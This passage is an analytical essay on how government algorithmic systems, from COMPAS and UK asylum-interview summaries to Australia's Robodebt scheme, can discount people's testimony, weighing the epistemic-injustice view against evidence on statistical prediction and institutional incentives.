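Catriona Gray's *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* (2023) classifies government AI systems by how they treat a person's testimony. A system can bypass the testimony (obviation), give it less weight than other evidence (diminishment), or test whether it is honest (impugnment).

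**Obviation.** COMPAS, the risk assessment for US defendants, draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. A defendant can report how often he got into fights at school, but can't add that he was protecting his brother. Gray argues that such an answer hardly counts as testimony, because the defendant doesn't know what the question is for or what officials will infer from it. The result is a probability, and a court can act on it without forming any belief about what this defendant is like. Gray accepts that bypassing what people say is sometimes fine, as in some medical settings, but objects when officials treat themselves as the only active participants. This view would allow a court to use a score and then hear the defendant properly.

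Gray's example of diminishment is Horizon, whose figures outweighed sub-postmasters' denials. The problem is less obvious in the language model that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has used since April 2026 to summarize asylum interviews. People fleeing persecution seldom carry proof of it, so the interview is often their main evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

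The summary is supposed to repeat what the claimant said, so the danger is that it leaves something out, not that it contradicts her as Horizon contradicted Seema Misra. Suppose a claimant explains that the police released her because her uncle paid a bribe, and the summary mentions only the release. An official who relies on it may wonder why her persecutors let her go and conclude that her story makes no sense.

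The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots that ran between May and December 2024. Officials who had AI summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Quality checks on a sample of decisions upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and none of the 11 officials interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision.

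However, specialists read every summary before the officials did and withdrew the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot provides little evidence about what officials do with faulty summaries. The designers had also left out references to the transcript, which made it harder to find the passage behind a sentence. Only 42% of the officials who answered a survey thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

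That level of checking did not continue. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, found that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. A summary can fail a check without affecting the decision, and the failure rate among all summaries may differ from the rate in such a small sample.

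The government says officials do not depend on the summaries. In *Asylum*, a minister's written reply to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026) states that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. An official who does so carefully can notice when a summary has left out a bribe. But the pilot saved time because officials got through transcripts faster, and the Home Office has not shown that they can do this and still notice what a summary omits.

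A claimant would notice at once if the summary left something out. But according to Illingworth, claimants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. EIN, an immigration law information service, describes a March 2026 legal opinion which warns that the tools may "filter out" crucial information. Open Rights Group argues that any summary involves omission and selection. So do the notes a tired official makes from a 50-page transcript, so the fair comparison is between what each leaves out. The Home Office has not published such a comparison. A newer model might well leave out less, but claimants still wouldn't be asked to check.

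**Impugnment.** iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project, set out to detect lies at the border. Its developers wanted to measure travelers' tiny facial movements to find what they called "biomarkers of deceit". Psychologists objected that lying has no reliable bodily signs. A traveler whom such a system flagged could not answer with facts, because the finding would concern their face, not anything they had said. Gray adds that developers can use recordings of travelers they judged truthful to train a system that discredits others.

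German asylum officials already check claimants' accounts against data from the claimants' phones. Scheel's *Epistemic domination by data extraction* draws on fieldwork at a German reception center, where officials used this data to verify which country people came from. Such a check can also help a claimant, since a record of years of calls to relatives in Aleppo may persuade an official who doubted that she was Syrian.

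### People who cannot compare experiences

Carmita Wood had a seminar to turn to, but Milano and Prunkl argue that people profiled by algorithms often have no equivalent, because each sees only their own results. They call this epistemic fragmentation. In one of their examples, researchers set a user's gender to female in Google's advertising settings and then saw fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs. A woman looking at her own screen would have seen ordinary job advertisements and had no reason to complain. Similarly, researchers rather than patients discovered the racial disparity in the US health-care algorithm's scores.

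Fragmentation can prevent people from developing a concept for a new kind of mistreatment, or prevent those in charge from adopting it. It can also prevent someone who knows what sex discrimination is from realizing that it explains why she got no interview. Each of these failures weakens testimony before anyone has a chance to disbelieve it.

The Horizon case shows how much comparing experiences can matter, although the system did not profile anyone. Many sub-postmasters recall the Post Office telling them that no one else was having trouble with Horizon, and some wondered whether they had made the mistakes themselves. Their complaints became far more persuasive once Alan Bates and others found one another. Prisoners can compare notes more easily than web users can. Glenn Rodriguez, a New York inmate, did this and identified the answer that had probably raised his COMPAS score.

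Applicants for jobs and loans were also isolated when decisions relied on paper files, because they never saw one another's. Automated systems may make unequal treatment easier to prove, because they keep records that an outsider can analyze. Researchers exposed unequal treatment by the health-care algorithm by checking a large hospital's data. Whether profiling leaves people worse off than paper files did therefore depends a good deal on who can access the combined results.

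Categories that developers fix in advance cause a related difficulty. Milano and Prunkl describe social media platforms that moderate posts using rigid categories that the users most affected cannot revise. Gray cites software that supposedly recognizes gender from a face, as if gender were a biological fact that a camera could detect. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has also used software that analyzes claimants' speech to help establish where they come from. A claimant who grew up in a refugee camp among speakers of several dialects may have a good explanation for an odd result, but a dialect label cannot express it, so the claimant needs an official who is willing to listen.

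### Does the argument need a prejudiced official?

The argument about machines is weakest on prejudice, which Fricker requires for testimonial injustice. The doctors who saw Kathryn's scores may have had nothing against her or anyone like her, and thinking highly of a machine is not a prejudice against anyone.

Giving a risk score too much weight can still cause a credibility deficit. Suppose 100 patients with high scores all deny misusing opioids, and 80 are telling the truth. A doctor who treats the score as strong proof gives each denial a 30% chance of being true, so the patients' deficit is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The doctor also puts the chance of misuse at 70% when it is really 20%, which overrates the case against each patient by the same 0.5. The two errors are equal because each denial is true only if the patient has not misused opioids, so the probabilities of misuse and of a true denial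 add up to 1.

Philosophers disagree about whether giving one speaker too much credibility leaves another with too little. Fricker held that it need not, because credibility is not a finite resource. José Medina argued that people judge credibility by comparison. Medina is right about cases where a person and a machine directly contradict each other. But if the doctor's only fault is a mistaken belief about a score, Fricker would classify the credibility deficit as an innocent error.

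Symons and Alvarado avoid the difficulty by changing the definition. It no longer requires prejudice, but the person's marginal or subordinate position must explain the deficit. They imagine a university dean deciding whether to pay to keep an art historian. Software that counts publications and citations indicates that her departure would not harm the university's reputation. Her department head disagrees, since art historians value exhibition catalogs and older work that such software often misses. The dean follows the software. Symons and Alvarado concede that the department head should defer if the software really is the better judge. To show that it isn't, they replace it with a consultant who knows nothing about art history and uses a checklist and a calculator. In that version, the dean is clearly wrong to ignore the department head.

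The example shows that the dean made a mistake, but not that the department head's rank explains it. Symons and Alvarado describe the injustice as overriding a subordinate expert for reasons unrelated to knowledge. But the dean's reason does relate to knowledge, because the dean wrongly thinks the software is more reliable than the department head. If the dean would also have believed the software over the university's president, the dean is not discounting anyone for being junior. To show that rank matters, Symons and Alvarado would need cases in which officials set aside the same output when someone more powerful disputed it.

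In other cases there is prejudice, but it does not come from AI's reputation for objectivity. *Presumption of dishonesty* examines how Dutch officials assess gay and lesbian asylum seekers. It traces the officials' disbelief to a stereotype of "bogus" claimants who invent stories for gain, and finds that they judge answers by how they think a truthful one would sound. Those claimants meet Fricker's definition even when no computer is involved. Prejudice can also get into a score through its inputs. Pozzi points out that using criminal history disadvantages racial minorities, whom US police watch more closely. In both cases, the machine may make the injustice worse.

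Elizabeth Anderson's *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012) offers a more general reply, arguing that institutions can shut out testimony without anyone deciding to. Suppose officials treat good education as a sign of reliability, which may be reasonable in each case. If a society gives some groups worse schools, officials will believe members of those groups less, even if no official is prejudiced. Individual officials cannot fix this by being more open-minded, so the institution has to change how it gathers and weighs evidence.

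Pozzi applies this to NarxCare. If one doctor dismisses a woman's pain out of sexism, an unprejudiced colleague may notice and correct it. But every hospital and pharmacy that uses the software sees the patient's score, and no single doctor can change it. Asylum summaries have a similar weakness. Fricker's remedy is a hearer who notices and corrects for their own prejudices, but even an ideal hearer cannot give weight to a bribe the summary left out unless they go back to the transcript.

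Anderson's account works best where an unfair inequality explains who gets disbelieved, as with patients whose criminal records partly reflect heavier policing. It applies less well to Kathryn if her dogs caused her scores, since a rich and well-connected pet owner could have had the same ones. Her complaint would be that she had no practical way to correct them, which is serious whatever group she belongs to. Some rules that exclude testimony are also justified. Courts, for example, refuse to hear some evidence for good reasons, and benefit offices have to close cases eventually.

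The reply also changes what the injustice view is about. Anderson can explain how officials wrong people without being prejudiced, but that explanation doesn't depend on anyone thinking machines are neutral. If a hospital ordered its staff to follow scores they all distrusted, patients' accounts would carry no more weight than if the staff trusted the scores.

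## The view that accurate systems should often outweigh testimony

Proponents of the accuracy view compare track records. If a score is right more often than the people it contradicts, disregarding it can hurt others, such as a child nobody checks on or a defendant who waits in jail although he would have come to court.

### Meehl's comparison

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked in a 1954 book whether experts or formulas are better at predicting what people will do. He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert judges the evidence informally, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule converts the evidence into a forecast based on how often things happened in the past. Either method can use any kind of evidence. A formula can include an interview if somebody codes the answers, and an expert can interpret a test score by intuition.

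Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1943 study in which counselors predicted college freshmen's grades. The counselors interviewed each student and had the student's aptitude score, high-school record, other test results, and an eight-page form the student had filled in. An equation that used only the aptitude score and high-school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counselors did, and men's grades better.

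Burgess had made a similar comparison when he devised his parole table. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that 30% of the men whom one prison psychiatrist expected to violate parole did so. The figure was 51% for both another psychiatrist and the table. The table also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

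Grove and several colleagues later collected 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant one like 60% of predictions correct versus 50%. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their training and experience made little difference to the results. A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions and found that statistical methods did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

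These studies compare formulas with experts' judgments of people, not with what those people say about themselves. A student may have told the truth in an interview that a counselor used poorly. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against an official's overall impression of someone's prospects than against an affected person's account of something they witnessed.

### Why formulas win on average

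Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose a group of people look identical in the data, and a fraction *q* of them turn out to have the outcome in question. A forecaster gives each of them the same probability *p*. Under a common measure called the Brier score, the penalty for each person is the squared gap between *p* and what happened, which counts as 1 or 0. The average penalty is:

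*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

If a forecast is penalized by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't), the average penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the group's actual rate. If 80 of 100 flagged claimants have undeclared earnings, an official who gives each an 80% chance has an average penalty of 0.16. A more confident official who says 95% has an average penalty of about 0.18. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of measure determines which method is best.

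The proof assumes that the official and the formula have the same information, but an official who reads the claimants' letters has information that the data match lacks. If the letters enabled the official to pick out the 20 claimants with nothing to declare, the penalty would fall to zero. The proof is therefore no reason to ignore the letters. Officials who read them may or may not predict better, and Meehl insisted on counting how often such predictions are right. If an expert says that a case is different, someone should check how often the expert has been right when saying so before.

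### Interviews that made predictions worse

Hearing from someone can make predictions about them less accurate. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted two fellow students' grades for a semester. The participants had useful background information about both, including earlier grades, and interviewed one. In some interviews, the interviewee secretly followed a system that produced random answers.

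The participants predicted less accurately for the students they had interviewed. Participants who had heard random answers were as confident in their impressions as those who had heard honest ones, and felt they had got to know the interviewee slightly better. The researchers then explained the whole experiment to another group of students and asked which kind of interview, if any, they would prefer when predicting grades. The students most often ranked no interview last, below even an interview with random answers.

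The researchers suggest that interviewers can make a coherent story out of almost anything, and that irrelevant details distract them from better evidence. An official might make the same mistake by relying on how sincere an asylum seeker seems. But an official who suspects fraud can also fit truthful answers into a story about fraud, so the experiment gives no special reason to doubt the person answering. The experiment also used open-ended conversations, which are quite different from a letter answering a specific allegation.

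### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared a machine-learned score with judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial, using New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Their model used the defendant's charges, criminal record and age to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date, which was the risk judges were supposed to consider under state law.

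Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed a court date. In a simulation, following the model could either reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. The researchers also built a model that imitated the judges' usual decisions, and it did better than the judges. Whatever else judges noticed in the courtroom seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

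No judge used the model, however, so the figures show what might have happened if judges had followed it. The researchers could not observe whether jailed defendants would have come to court, so they estimated this by comparing strict and lenient judges. That method works only if the two groups of judges had defendants who were similar in ways the records did not capture. Judges may also have had aims besides preventing missed court dates, such as keeping a parent at home. The model was not given defendants' explanations of, say, an earlier absence. New York has since changed its bail law, and the study is best read as historical evidence that judges often misjudge risk.

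### A trial in child protection

*Better Together*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a randomized trial of a predictive score in one Colorado county. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that, like Allegheny County's, predicted foster care placement. The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and left out the current allegation.

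Children whose scores were available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a drop of about 0.03 admissions per child from an average of 0.17. This result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The trial found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or the agency removed them from home, but it was too small to rule out a sizable effect on removals.

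The scores also seem to have spared some families an investigation. Without scores, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children. With scores, they investigated the two groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is uncertain. The result still shows how a score could support a parent who truthfully says that nothing is wrong.

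The score led workers to choose different children at similar levels of risk, but they did not simply follow it. They investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring ones. With the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate later came to less harm. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from searching through old records and let them concentrate on how the new allegation fitted the family's history.

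Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored the algorithm, children would have done no better than they did when workers had the scores and made their own decisions. The agency would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

The trial supports giving officials a score, but not much in it supports letting the score overrule people. It also provides little evidence about how officials should treat a family's own account, because teams made their decisions before an investigator visited. Families the agency did not investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. The testimony that workers considered alongside the score came from callers, about three-quarters of whom had a legal duty to report, as teachers, police officers and doctors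 do.

### What a charge of injustice has to show

In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) applies the accuracy view to medicine and challenges the injustice view. Critics of medical AI often warn that it will cause epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers. Hummel replies that these critics need evidence that doctors discount what patients say because of prejudice or something else that makes the treatment unjust. Studies showing automation bias among clinicians do not provide that evidence. Critics also need to show that the patient's account deserved more weight, which depends on how accurate it is compared with the system's output.

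Hummel draws on the philosopher Morten Byskov's condition that people can suffer epistemic injustice only if they have relevant knowledge. Airline passengers care a great deal about landing safely, but a pilot does not wrong them as knowers by ignoring their advice on how to fly. Whether someone meets this condition depends on the question. A well-tested score may predict a patient's chance of becoming addicted next year better than she can, but she may be a better source on whether she took someone else's pills last week.

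Hummel also separates framing a medical problem from solving it. Framing includes deciding what counts as a disease and which outcomes matter. Software can influence these choices. For example, a program that monitors opioid prescriptions may lead a hospital to aim for fewer prescriptions, even though its patients want less pain. A very accurate score for opioid misuse would not correct that mistake, and patients' experience may be essential to noticing it. Hummel therefore asks whether people can still challenge and revise the framing once the software is in use. Once they have settled on a suitable framing, it makes sense to ask whether the system is more accurate than the judgment it would replace and whether it improves care.

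Hummel sides with the critics on NarxCare, the opioid-risk software in Kathryn's case. A 2021 study by Cochran and colleagues compared one of the software's measures with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. Patients whom the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. The software may therefore have cast doubt on people with especially good reasons to ask for pain relief. Patients can then be disbelieved because of a score that is less reliable than their own word. Hummel concludes that this is an epistemic injustice caused by the score's inaccuracy.

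That verdict is hard to reconcile with a demand for evidence of prejudice, because Cochran and colleagues measured the score's errors, not doctors' attitudes. It fits better with Anderson's view that institutions can wrong people even if no one in them is prejudiced. The verdict also depends on the software staying inaccurate. Hummel thinks that if a future version were reliable enough, setting aside a patient's account might not be an injustice, or might be one that better care could outweigh.

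Demanding evidence can be unfair to patients. Fibromyalgia causes pain that standard tests do not detect, so a doctor who insists on a test result may repeat the dismissal the patient is complaining about. Hummel accepts this risk and argues for a broader definition of evidence. In practice, though, the company selling the score can often run a validation study, which a patient can't do.

### The broken leg

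Meehl supplied the best-known exception to his own rule. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody who knew this would still trust the formula. Affected people often supply such facts. For example, Kathryn's dogs had taken the opioids, and the café had paid the benefit claimant Dana two months late. Each fact may be too rare for a system's designers to include, but Grove and Meehl acknowledge that many different rare facts can together affect a lot of people.

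Grove and Meehl still think that experts make too many exceptions. When an expert agrees with the formula, both are right equally often. If experts were usually right when they disagreed with it, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they are not, so experts must tend to be wrong when they disagree with the formula.

This conclusion is about disagreements in general, so it can hide good exceptions among bad ones. Suppose an expert disagrees with a formula in 20 cases. Five involve a real broken leg, and the expert gets all of them right. In the other 15, the expert has weighed the same facts differently and gets four right. The formula is right in 11 of the 20 cases, even though the expert was right to make the five broken-leg exceptions. Grove and Meehl accept that this could happen, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it. They advise experts to depart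 from a formula only for a very clear reason.

A broken leg is a clear reason to override a prediction because anyone can verify the cast and everyone knows what it prevents. A prisoner's new determination to stay sober is harder to verify, and its effect on his behavior is less certain. Kathryn's explanation is both verifiable and clear in its effect, since a call to the vet could confirm it and drugs that her dogs took are not drugs she misused. Dana's is clear in its effect, but she cannot prove when she did the work. Meehl's exception is therefore most useful to people who have proof or whose official is willing to look for it.

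Critics also object that an average cannot settle what is true of one person. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a six-chamber revolver with one bullet or one with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he will play only once.

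This reply is a good one when nobody knows what will happen, but in a dispute about the past, the affected person may know what happened. If a flag is right 80% of the time, an official who always sides with it will be wrong about 20 of every 100 people flagged, and those 20 may be able to explain why the flag is wrong.

The odds also depend on the group an official compares someone with. Meehl, who was 75, illustrated this with his own chance of dying within a year. It rose if the actuary knew about his damaged heart valve, fell if the actuary also knew that he walked five miles a day, and rose again if the actuary learned of another heart problem. Each figure was correct for its group. But ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 possible groups, and many will contain too few people for a reliable estimate. When Dana explains herself, she is in effect asking the official to compare her with claimants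 whose employers paid late, instead of with everyone with an undeclared payment.

A good record can also go out of date. Recht points out that medical risk scores sometimes stay unchanged for decades even though they lose accuracy within years. An official who defers to a score because of its record needs to know that the record is recent and comes from people similar to the person being scored.

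### A model that learned from patients' pain

An accurate system can also support a person's account. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. A doctor might conclude that the extra pain has a cause outside the knee, or that the patient is exaggerating.

*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) describes a model trained to predict, from X-rays, how much pain patients reported. A model trained to match radiologists' grades instead would have missed whatever the grades miss. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's predictions from the same X-rays accounted for 43%. The X-rays evidently contained signs of pain that the standard grades had missed.

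The researchers got this result by training the model to predict what patients said, which is a framing choice in Hummel's sense. A doctor who saw the predictions would have more reason to believe many of the patients, although the study did not test whether doctors would believe them. Relying on the model could also hurt patients whose pain it fails to detect, because the radiologist's reading and the model's prediction would both count against them. Even with the model, more than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained.

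## The view that institutions do the discounting

An official can side with a computer without trusting it, because the office doesn't have time to check. Supporters of the institutional view think this is common. They hold that agencies disbelieve people when doing so causes the agency little trouble, and that officials cite the computer's objectivity afterwards, when asked to justify the decision.

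### Why disbelief is cheap

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, describes an example in *Automating Inequality* (2018). In 2006, Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to process applications for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Call centers and online forms replaced applicants' local caseworkers, and staff could close a case for "failure to cooperate" if a document went missing or the applicant missed an appointment. From 2006 to 2008 the state denied more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before. More people may have applied as the economy worsened, so the figure doesn't show how much of the rise the new system caused.

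One woman, Omega Young, called to explain that she would miss an appointment because she was in the hospital with cancer. She lost her Medicaid anyway, and won her appeal the day after she died. No one had to think she was lying, or that a computer was neutral, for her explanation to make no difference. Eubanks compares such systems to the county poorhouses of the nineteenth century, and argues that the technology lets the public keep its distance from harsh decisions about poor people.

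Research on blame avoidance suggests why even a well-meaning official might act this way. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that voters notice losses more than gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials protect themselves, for example by following a fixed procedure or leaving individuals to bear a risk. An official who wrongly believes Dana, the benefit claimant with the late café payment, may have to explain the loss to an auditor, while one who wrongly disbelieves her can say that the procedure required it and will probably hear no more unless she appeals. Porter also thought that rules protect officials, but the engineers he studied faced critics who could redo the calculations.

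An agency can make it even easier to disbelieve someone by moving the burden of proof to that person, who then loses if neither side has evidence. It can save more money by cutting the staff who used to look for evidence. It can also make it hard for the person to reply through the time, paperwork and worry involved in dealing with the state, which Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan call administrative burdens.

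This invented example shows how these changes work together. An agency flags 100 people as owing A$2,000 each, but 60 of them owe nothing. Checking a case costs A$200. If staff check every case first, the agency collects A$80,000 from the 40 who owe money and spends A$20,000 on checks, leaving A$60,000. If it instead bills everyone and checks only the cases of people who object, and 20 of the 60 manage to object, it collects A$160,000 and spends A$4,000, leaving A$156,000. Most of the extra money comes from people who owed nothing and did not object. If all 100 objected, both methods would leave the same amount.

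### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made all of these changes at once. The fullest account of it comes from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The Commission's overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). For years before the scheme, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, had compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. The department treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

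From 2015, the department treated the employer's figure as enough to raise a debt unless the person disproved it. It planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. Staff first ran a manual version. After the full online system launched in September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week.

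### The averaging error

Australian law bases benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but employers could report one total for the whole financial year. The software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer gave.

The worker in the earlier example earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then claims benefit for the other 13 and truthfully declares no income. If the employer's report covers the full year, the software assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights.

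Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An averaged income of A$1,000 reduces the benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates an overpayment of A$5,850, and the department's 10% penalty brings the bill to A$6,435, though the worker owes nothing. Averaging also understates the worker's income by A$1,000 in each fortnight of work, but this doesn't reduce the bill, because the worker wasn't claiming the benefit then.

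Another person might have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it while claiming benefits for the same 13 fortnights. That person's tax total and declarations would be identical to the honest worker's, so the software would produce the same debt, but this time it would be correct. Only evidence of when each person earned the money could distinguish the two cases.

Irregular earnings were foreseeable. Peter Whiteford notes in Austaxpolicy that Australia had amended its social security legislation more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work.

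### What recipients had to prove

To clear themselves, recipients had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier. When the scheme began, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers, like Dana's café, had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. British child benefit checks later put a similar burden on parents whose travel records looked suspicious.

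Many people never replied, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, which could be years out of date for former recipients. Other people logged in and confirmed the correct annual total, without any warning that the software would average it and bill them. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

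Sending payslips did not always help. One worker with irregular shifts told a Senate committee that Centrelink had told them to guess each fortnight's earnings, then demanded a large repayment. The worker said they had handed over some payslips, "but that didn't change a thing" (testimony reproduced by barnoldlaw, 2022).

Staff often could not help either. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* include a whistleblower's complaint that Centrelink officers could not check the automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. As demand for help grew, the department hired short-term workers who lacked the necessary expertise, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Meanwhile, people who did not pay could lose part of their benefit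 or their tax refund.

### What officials knew

Some officials had doubts before the scheme existed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes an April 2014 email in which Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, asked why the department needed further verification before using "trusted third party data". That July, a department lawyer raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts. The legal team suggested telling people they might have a debt without stating an amount. Ryman wrote to colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Another official later testified that the consensus in discussions with the lawyers was that internal reviews and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts.

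In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, also advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, two ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Based on a pilot, the Royal Commission found that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, according to the Self Employed Australia extracts.

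By January 2017, newspapers were full of stories about mistaken debts. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate notices. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Officials handed over the 2014 legal advice only when the Ombudsman pressed for it, and falsely said the department had since changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information.

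Some recipients did win appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where members set aside debts because an average could not by itself prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them.

In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging, but nobody had the advice finalized. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had reached the same conclusion and when it was about to settle a court case it could not expect to win. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts worth A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475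 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Disbelieving people cost the government little until they could sue together, but the scheme has now cost it more than A$2.4 billion.

The two commissions disagreed about how dishonest the officials were. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services about averaging and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015. It also accepted that some officials honestly thought the plan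 was lawful, since compliance officers had long used averages as a last resort.

An official could believe that using an average was lawful without believing that the average was accurate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed ignorance of social security law, an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a senior official to deliver the scheme. These causes support the institutional view even if most officials were honest, because none of them requires anyone to trust a computer.

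### Did anyone have to trust the computer?

If officials doubted the averages and used them anyway, trust in the machine was not the main cause of Robodebt. The manual version also supports this, since staff were already raising debts from employers' figures when people did not respond. Ryman's phrase "trusted third party data" suggests that reputation had some influence on the design, but the trust was in the tax office's records, which gave annual totals rather than fortnightly earnings.

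A supporter of the injustice view can reply that the scheme could not have lasted four years unless the public and the department's staff had treated its output as fact. Ministers did behave as if claims of accuracy mattered. The Royal Commission found that Stuart Robert, a later minister, had defended the debts with statistics he "knew could not be right", the Goulburn Post reported. It also found that the Ombudsman's report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. That legitimacy, though, came from the Ombudsman's reputation for independence rather than a computer's reputation for objectivity.

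The reply is weaker for staff. If officers had believed the results, managers would have had little reason to stop them from checking. It's harder to tell what recipients believed from the fact that they paid. Some may have assumed that the tax office's records were better than their own memory of a job five years earlier, much as some sub-postmasters blamed themselves for Horizon's shortfalls. Others knew the debt was wrong but paid because they had no payslips or were afraid of losing a tax refund.

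Prejudice against people on benefits is another possible explanation. In January 2015 Morrison said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although the evidence before the Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule. If officials doubted recipients because of a stereotype that people on benefits are cheats, that was a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, whatever the officials thought of the software.

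### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate the effect of AI's reputation from the effect of institutional constraints. Researchers would give benefit officials identical disputed files, telling half of them that an automated match had found the discrepancy and the other half that a colleague had estimated it. Within each group, some officials would have time to contact employers, while others would have a heavy caseload and a rule that claimants without payslips lose. If reputation leads officials to disbelieve claimants, their decisions should depend on the source of the discrepancy even when they have plenty of time to check. If the institution is the cause, their decisions should depend on the caseload and the rule but not on the source. If the source matters only to officials who are short of time, both explanations would be partly right.

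Agencies' records could provide another test, because automated checks can also find that an agency has paid someone too little. An agency that trusts its software should pay these people as readily as it bills those it overpaid. If it bills automatically but demands payslips before paying arrears, trust in the software cannot explain the difference.

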